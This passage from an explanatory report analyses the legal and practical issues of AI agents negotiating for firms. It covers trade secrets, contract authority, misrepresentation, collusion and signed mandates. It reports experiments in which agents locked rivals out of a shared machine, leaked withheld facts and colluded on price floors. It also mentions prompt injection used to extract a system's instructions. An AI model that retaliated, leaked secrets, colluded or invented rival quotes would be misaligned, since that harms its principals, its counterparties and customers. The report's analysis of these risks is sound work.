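None of these experiments was a commercial negotiation, so their rates of sabotage or nuclear use do not show how often purchasing agents will fight. In Project Deal, where agents could walk away and find another partner, nothing escalated. But those agents were trading cheap goods among colleagues, and Anthropic had not given them incompatible tasks. A manufacturer with only one possible supplier, or a firm already in a lawsuit, cannot walk away as easily as those agents could.

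The programming experiment is the closest to business because the agents had ordinary tasks and no instructions to defeat anyone. It shows that a conflict can start even when nobody has told an agent to be hostile. All three agents in each run were copies of one model, so the experiment doesn't show how two different models would behave. The 120 runs per model also repeated the same basic dispute, so the results are better evidence about that dispute than about disputes in general.

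Simulated stakes may make a model behave worse or better than it would with real ones. It may treat a nuclear crisis as a game to win but be more careful with a real customer, or it may notice that it is in a test and behave better. In the programming experiment, a Mythos Preview agent considered locking the others out but noted that this could harm "real colleagues". That agent treated the harm as possibly real, but other agents went ahead with lockouts.

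How far an agent can escalate depends on its powers as well as its reasoning. The programming agents could lock one another out because they controlled the machine. A negotiating agent that can only send messages cannot do that, but one connected to a firm's ordering and payment systems could suspend a delivery or withhold a payment. The manufacturer can let its agent bargain but leave those steps to a person, especially when the agent would be responding to something it thinks the supplier has done.

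The truces are harder to copy because the manufacturer's agent may not be able to safely reveal all its instructions, as a programming agent could. Its instructions may include the $100 limit and the launch. No experiment described here tested whether agents can end a conflict while keeping such secrets. An agent strictly forbidden to discuss its instructions might be unable to give the explanation needed for a truce.

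The manufacturer can prepare a limited explanation for its agent to give. If the supplier proposes delivery in eight weeks, the agent could say that its instructions require four, that it has no authority to change them, and that the supplier can contact a named buyer. This reveals that the date is firm, but not why. If deliveries stop without explanation, the agent should ask what instructions the supplier's agent has before assuming bad faith, and pass the matter to the buyer if the answer doesn't resolve it.

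A firm can also test this before it uses an agent, by running a practice negotiation in which the other side cancels an order because of conflicting instructions. The firm could then see whether the agent asks for an explanation, retaliates or reveals confidential information. It should run the test with and without a deadline, and repeat each version with different wording, since a single peaceful run could be luck.

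## What the law and the mandate require of a negotiating agent

An agent that explains its position to end a dispute may reveal confidential information. If the supplier's agent describes the curing step to the manufacturer, a court will stop the manufacturer from using the step only if it still counts as a trade secret.

### The legal test for a trade secret

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have independent economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily discover it by proper means. EU Directive 2016/943 protects information that people in the relevant trade don't generally know or have ready access to, that has commercial value because it is secret, and that its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep secret.

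The curing step probably has the necessary value under both laws. The manufacturer's $100 limit is a harder case. The first *Restatement of Torts*, an influential 1939 summary of American law, excluded one-off facts such as the amount of a secret bid. The 2016 Act covers all forms of financial and business information and has no such exclusion, so a firm could argue that its limit qualifies. But it would also have to show how much the leak had added to the price, which it will rarely know.

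Neither law lists the steps that count as reasonable. In *Rockwell Graphic Systems v. DEV Industries* (1991), a US appeals court weighed costs against benefits, since perfect security can cost more than it is worth. By that standard, a supplier would need to justify giving its sales agent the curing step, because the agent can sell coating without it and the supplier would lose almost nothing by leaving it out. Telling the agent to keep the step confidential would be a weak defense, because in tests such as MAGPIE, agents have revealed facts from explicit lists of what to withhold.

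An agent that is selling a licence for the step may need to know more. The supplier should then have the manufacturer sign a confidentiality agreement before the agents communicate, and make sure that the company providing the model can't keep or reuse the data. In *Does Your AI Need a Boss?*, Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton recommend backing up written instructions with restricted access, approval gates and logs, and testing agents periodically under adversarial conditions. Their advice is about supervising agents generally, but the same records would help a supplier prove that it had taken reasonable steps.

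### Whether a leak ends the protection

If the manufacturer has signed a confidentiality agreement, the step remains protected and the manufacturer may not use it without permission. Without an agreement, the supplier is in a much weaker position, because the US Supreme Court said in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no obligation to protect it loses the right to it.

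The 2016 Act is more lenient toward a party that discloses a secret by accident. A recipient that knows, or has reason to know, that it received a trade secret by mistake may not use it, unless it materially changed its position before that point. A supplier that finds the leak in its logs should therefore notify the manufacturer the same day, before the manufacturer builds a production line. The EU directive has no matching clause. One customer's knowledge doesn't make a step generally known in the trade, but the supplier would probably have to argue that the manufacturer acquired it in a way contrary to honest commercial practices.

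The supplier has a better case if the other side tricked its agent. Under the US Act, improper means include misrepresentation and inducing someone to breach a duty of secrecy, which would probably cover a false claim that the owner had consented. Prompt injection may also qualify. OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, argued this in a 2025 lawsuit accusing a competitor, Pathway Medical, of using it to extract the instructions of OpenEvidence's system. Asking many individually harmless questions might also be improper. In *Compulife Software v. Newman* (2020), a US appeals court held that using a bot to collect millions of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though anyone could look up a single quote on a public website.

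However, the law offers little protection against a supplier that works out the manufacturer's limit from its offers. The manufacturer sent those offers voluntarily, and both laws allow people to learn from studying what they have lawfully received.

No court appears to have ruled on a case in which one firm's negotiating agent revealed a trade secret to another firm's agent, and neither US nor EU authorities appear to have issued guidance on such disclosures. Firms are relying on rules that courts developed for careless employees and dishonest visitors.

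### When an agent's agreement binds its principal

Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute that every US state except New York has adopted, two parties' *electronic agents* can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. The official comment compares such a program to a tool whose user is responsible for the results. The drafters also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the law. Anthropic's statement after Project Deal that the policy and legal frameworks for AI models that transact for people "simply don't exist yet" therefore goes too far where forming a contract is concerned.

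Section 14 does not settle what happens when an agent exceeds its mandate. Suppose the manufacturer's agent agrees to pay $110 a unit when its limit was $100. If a human employee had done this, the contract would normally still bind the manufacturer, provided that the manufacturer's own conduct had led the supplier to reasonably believe that the employee could agree to that price. Lawyers call this *apparent authority*. American law does not regard software as an agent in the full legal sense, so a court might apply the doctrine by analogy or treat the agent's message as the manufacturer's own. Either way, the manufacturer would probably have to pay the $110.

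Chandrasekhar and colleagues advise companies to distinguish between what an agent can access and what it is authorized to do. That is sound advice for the manufacturer's own staff, but the supplier sees only an order and can't tell whether the agent has exceeded a secret price limit. The manufacturer can address this by announcing a different restriction, for example that no order above $5 million is valid until a named buyer signs it. The supplier then knows when the agent can't commit the firm, without learning anything about the price limit.

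The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. A model law has no force until a country enacts it. Under this one, a contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed what an automated system did. The parties can agree on how to attribute the system's actions. If they don't, the actions are attributed to whoever uses the system to carry them out. A party can't rely on an action by the other party's system if it knew, or should have known, that the other party could not reasonably have expected that action. This would help a manufacturer whose agent agreed to pay a supplier $1,000 a unit. It probably wouldn't help if the agent agreed to $110, because that price wouldn't look like a mistake to the supplier.

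In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled that a trading platform had no right to cancel trades between two programs in which one cryptocurrency was sold for another at about 250 times the market rate. To decide whether the seller had knowingly exploited a mistake, the majority considered what the seller's programmer knew when writing the program and up to the time of the trades. This approach worked because the program followed fixed rules. A language model's offers don't follow from rules that someone wrote, so it is unclear whose knowledge would count.

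*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) arose after the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy did not allow this. Air Canada argued that the bot was "responsible for its own actions", as IDM's *AI Agents Could Soon Be Making Deals With Each Other* recounts. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The case is weaker authority than its fame suggests, because it came from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings don't bind other courts, and it concerned a careless statement rather than whether a bot can sign a contract.

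### Withholding a fact and misstating one

Rule 4.1 of the American Bar Association's Model Rules of Professional Conduct forbids lawyers from knowingly making a false statement of material fact to a third person. A comment on the rule adds that a lawyer generally has no duty to inform the other side of relevant facts, but that a partly true but misleading statement can be a misrepresentation. Another comment exempts some statements that negotiators don't ordinarily take as fact, such as estimates of price or value and statements about what settlement a party intends to accept.

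The table applies the rule to messages the manufacturer's agent might send, as if a lawyer had written them.

| Message | The truth | Likely status |
|---|---|---|
| "We don't discuss our schedule." | The launch is in six weeks | Allowed |
| "This coating isn't worth more than $85 to us." | It would pay $100 | Ordinarily allowed |
| "We aren't launching anything this year." | The launch is in six weeks | Misstatement |
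| "Another supplier has quoted us $70." | No one has | Misstatement |

A 2006 ethics opinion from the association makes the same distinction. A lawyer may overstate a client's unwillingness to compromise, but may not claim that a benefit would cost $100 per employee when the lawyer knows it would cost $20.

Rule 4.1 governs only lawyers, and only in states that have adopted it. It doesn't cover software or purchasing managers, but the general law of fraud and misrepresentation applies to the firms they work for. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord who had allegedly invented a competing offer. An agent that makes up a rival quote could therefore expose its principal to a claim even if nobody told it to lie. If the principal didn't know about the false quote, that could defeat a claim that requires intent, but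 it would be a weak defense against a claim like Moffatt's, which required only a lack of reasonable care.

Giving an agent a false limit of $85 has a small advantage here, because the agent is telling the truth when it tells the supplier that it has no authority to pay more.

An agent must disclose some facts even if nobody asks. If the supplier's agent has described the standard coating, which softens at 120°C, as suitable for any machine part and then learns that the part runs at 140°C, it has to correct the statement. American courts can also treat silence as a misrepresentation when one party knows that the other is mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract and good faith requires a correction. French law is stricter. Under article 1112-1 of the Civil Code, a party must share information that it knows to be decisive for the other's consent if the other legitimately doesn't know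 it or trusts the first party to provide it. The duty doesn't cover estimates of value, so a French buyer can keep its limit confidential.

Statutes add duties for particular goods. American employers need safety data sheets for hazardous chemicals, and the manufacturer of a hazardous coating has to supply them. The manufacturer may sometimes withhold an ingredient's exact identity as a trade secret, but it must still describe the dangers. The EU's AI Act also requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That rule would not cover a message read only by another agent.

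The agent's instructions therefore need to list the facts it must volunteer, and a person should handle any question about a listed fact that the firm wants to withhold.

### What competitors may not tell each other

A supplier may tell a customer what it plans to charge next year, but it is not allowed to agree on that price with another supplier. If customers can switch to the cheapest seller, each seller has a reason to undercut the others, but that reason weakens once each seller knows what the others intend to do.

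Anthropic's August 2026 report on groups of agents includes a game that tested whether selling agents would collude. Three to eight agents had the same wholesale cost, and each was maximising its own profit. They played *Bertrand competition*, a standard model in which sellers set prices and buyers go to the cheapest, so a seller can take the market by undercutting the rest by a penny. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. Anthropic then removed every direct channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

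Anthropic describes both results as collusion, but the second, matching prices, is ambiguous. Sellers with identical costs should also end up at identical prices, close to cost, when they compete fiercely. Matching is evidence of collusion only if prices stayed well above cost, and Anthropic doesn't report the prices. It also doesn't break the results down by the number of sellers.

Economic theory does explain how prices could stay high without any messages. Suppose *n* sellers share a total profit of *M* per round, so each gets *M*/*n*. A seller that undercuts the others takes nearly all of *M* once, after which a price war leaves everyone with nothing. If a seller values a profit in the next round at δ times the same profit today, keeping prices high is worth more than undercutting when

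*M*/*n* × 1/(1 − δ) ≥ *M*, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*

Three sellers therefore need a δ of at least two thirds, and eight sellers need at least seven eighths. They also have to notice quickly when someone undercuts them, and a public board updated every round makes that easy.

The two versions of the game have very different legal consequences. US and EU competition law both forbid competitors from agreeing on minimum prices. Independently matching a public price is generally lawful, even when customers pay as much as they would under an agreement. A firm can remove its agents' private channel, but it can hardly operate without seeing market prices.

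The law is unsettled on whether a firm is liable for an agreement that its agent made unprompted. The nearest European precedent is probably *VM Remonts* (2016). A consultant in Latvia prepared competing bids for three companies seeking to supply food to schools, and used one client's prices to set the others'. The EU's Court of Justice held that a client is liable for such a contractor's conduct if the client directed the contractor, knew of the scheme, or could reasonably have foreseen it and accepted the risk. After Anthropic's experiment, a seller would find it hard to claim that it could not have foreseen collusion between pricing agents.

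The Latvian consultant also resembles a purchasing or sales agent that serves many clients. If two suppliers use the same vendor's agent and it draws on both their files, each may in effect learn the other's prices without communicating. France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, estimated that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together held more than 84% of the global market for AI agents in May 2026 (*Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026*). Many competitors will therefore run agents on the same model. Anthropic warns that such agents tend to act alike and that competition can disappear as a result. According to Clubic's *Les agents IA négocient à votre place*, several companies told the French authority that they feared algorithmic collusion if agents began negotiating prices with one another.

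As a buyer, the manufacturer can normally use one supplier's quote to bargain with another, unless it has promised to keep the quote confidential. But if it starts producing its own coating, as in the earlier dispute, the supplier becomes its competitor as well as its source. The two firms should then not exchange a delivery plan that contains the supplier's future prices to other customers, and the agent's mandate has to change to reflect the new relationship.

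### A signed mandate

In October, the Financial Times article *Anthropic turns to lawyers to help AI agents strike deals* (2026) reported that Anthropic was consulting law firms. According to NDTV Profit, the report relies on two unnamed people familiar with the company's thinking, and Anthropic declined to comment. The company is considering when an agent should consult its user, how far it should trust other agents, and how hard it should push, according to The Insider, a Russian news site.

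One idea under consideration is for the user to sign a document confirming the agent's task and the rules it must follow. Realtid's *AI ska förhandla din lön* compares this document to a power of attorney. French law calls such a power a *mandat*, and Clubic notes that its holder can do nothing outside its terms. An AI system isn't a person, so the comparison doesn't by itself give the document legal effect.

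A signed mandate could still solve the problem of the $110 order. The supplier's agent would check the signature, read that orders above $5 million need a named buyer's approval, and determine that it had no contract yet. The supplier's version of the mandate should contain only what the supplier needs, such as the types of contract the agent can sign, the date its authority ends and the person to contact. The price limit and the reasons for the delivery date belong in a private version.

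The signature would prove who issued the mandate and that nobody had altered it since. The manufacturer would still need the technical safeguards that keep an agent within its limits, because a signature cannot ensure that the agent will obey the mandate.

### Certification and who writes the rules

According to Realtid, Anthropic's Project Swap report suggests a comparison with American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for their clients. Brokers and advisers must also pass licensing exams. AI agents might need a similar certificate, and a test of whether they have understood their clients.

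A duty to seek the best price is easier to check for shares, which trade at public prices, than for an order of coating with its own delivery and warranty terms. An exam would also have to cover more than the model, because in Liu's tests one set of secrecy instructions cut the number of deals the same model made by more than half. A certificate for a model would therefore be of little use in judging an agent that a firm had configured itself. The test of understanding may be the most useful part, because Project Swap's agents failed mainly for lack of information about what their principals wanted.

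Clubic notes that until a law exists, the companies that design the agents write the rules. These companies understand the technology and can change every agent they sell at once, which no legislature can do. But they also have customers on both sides. A lawyer who wanted to represent the supplier and the manufacturer in the same negotiation would normally need informed written consent from both, and no comparable rule applies to a developer whose model bargains for each of them. Any instruction to treat the counterpart fairly also leaves someone worse off. In Project Swap, agents told to look after everyone accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often as agents told to be ruthless. The principal or a legislature should decide whether to accept that loss, and the developer should at least disclose the default.

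Rules of conduct would do nothing about unequal access to good agents either. Vaccaro expects agents to help people who could never afford a negotiator, but warns that they could widen inequalities if the wealthy get the best ones first. Clubic cites OpenAI's personal agents, which run on GPT-6 Astra and are available only on two paid plans. The French authority has called for open standards for shopping by AI agents, so that no dominant company can dictate the rules of that market.

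The complexity scientist Baronchelli (2026), in *Who governs the swarm?*, expects a few platforms to govern their own agents tightly, with nobody able to settle disputes between them. This is less of a problem for two firms with a contract, since they can name a court or an arbitrator in it. It is much more serious for customers of sellers whose agents have matched one another's prices without any agreement. Those customers pay more, but the agents have broken no developer's rules, and the customers may have no one to sue.
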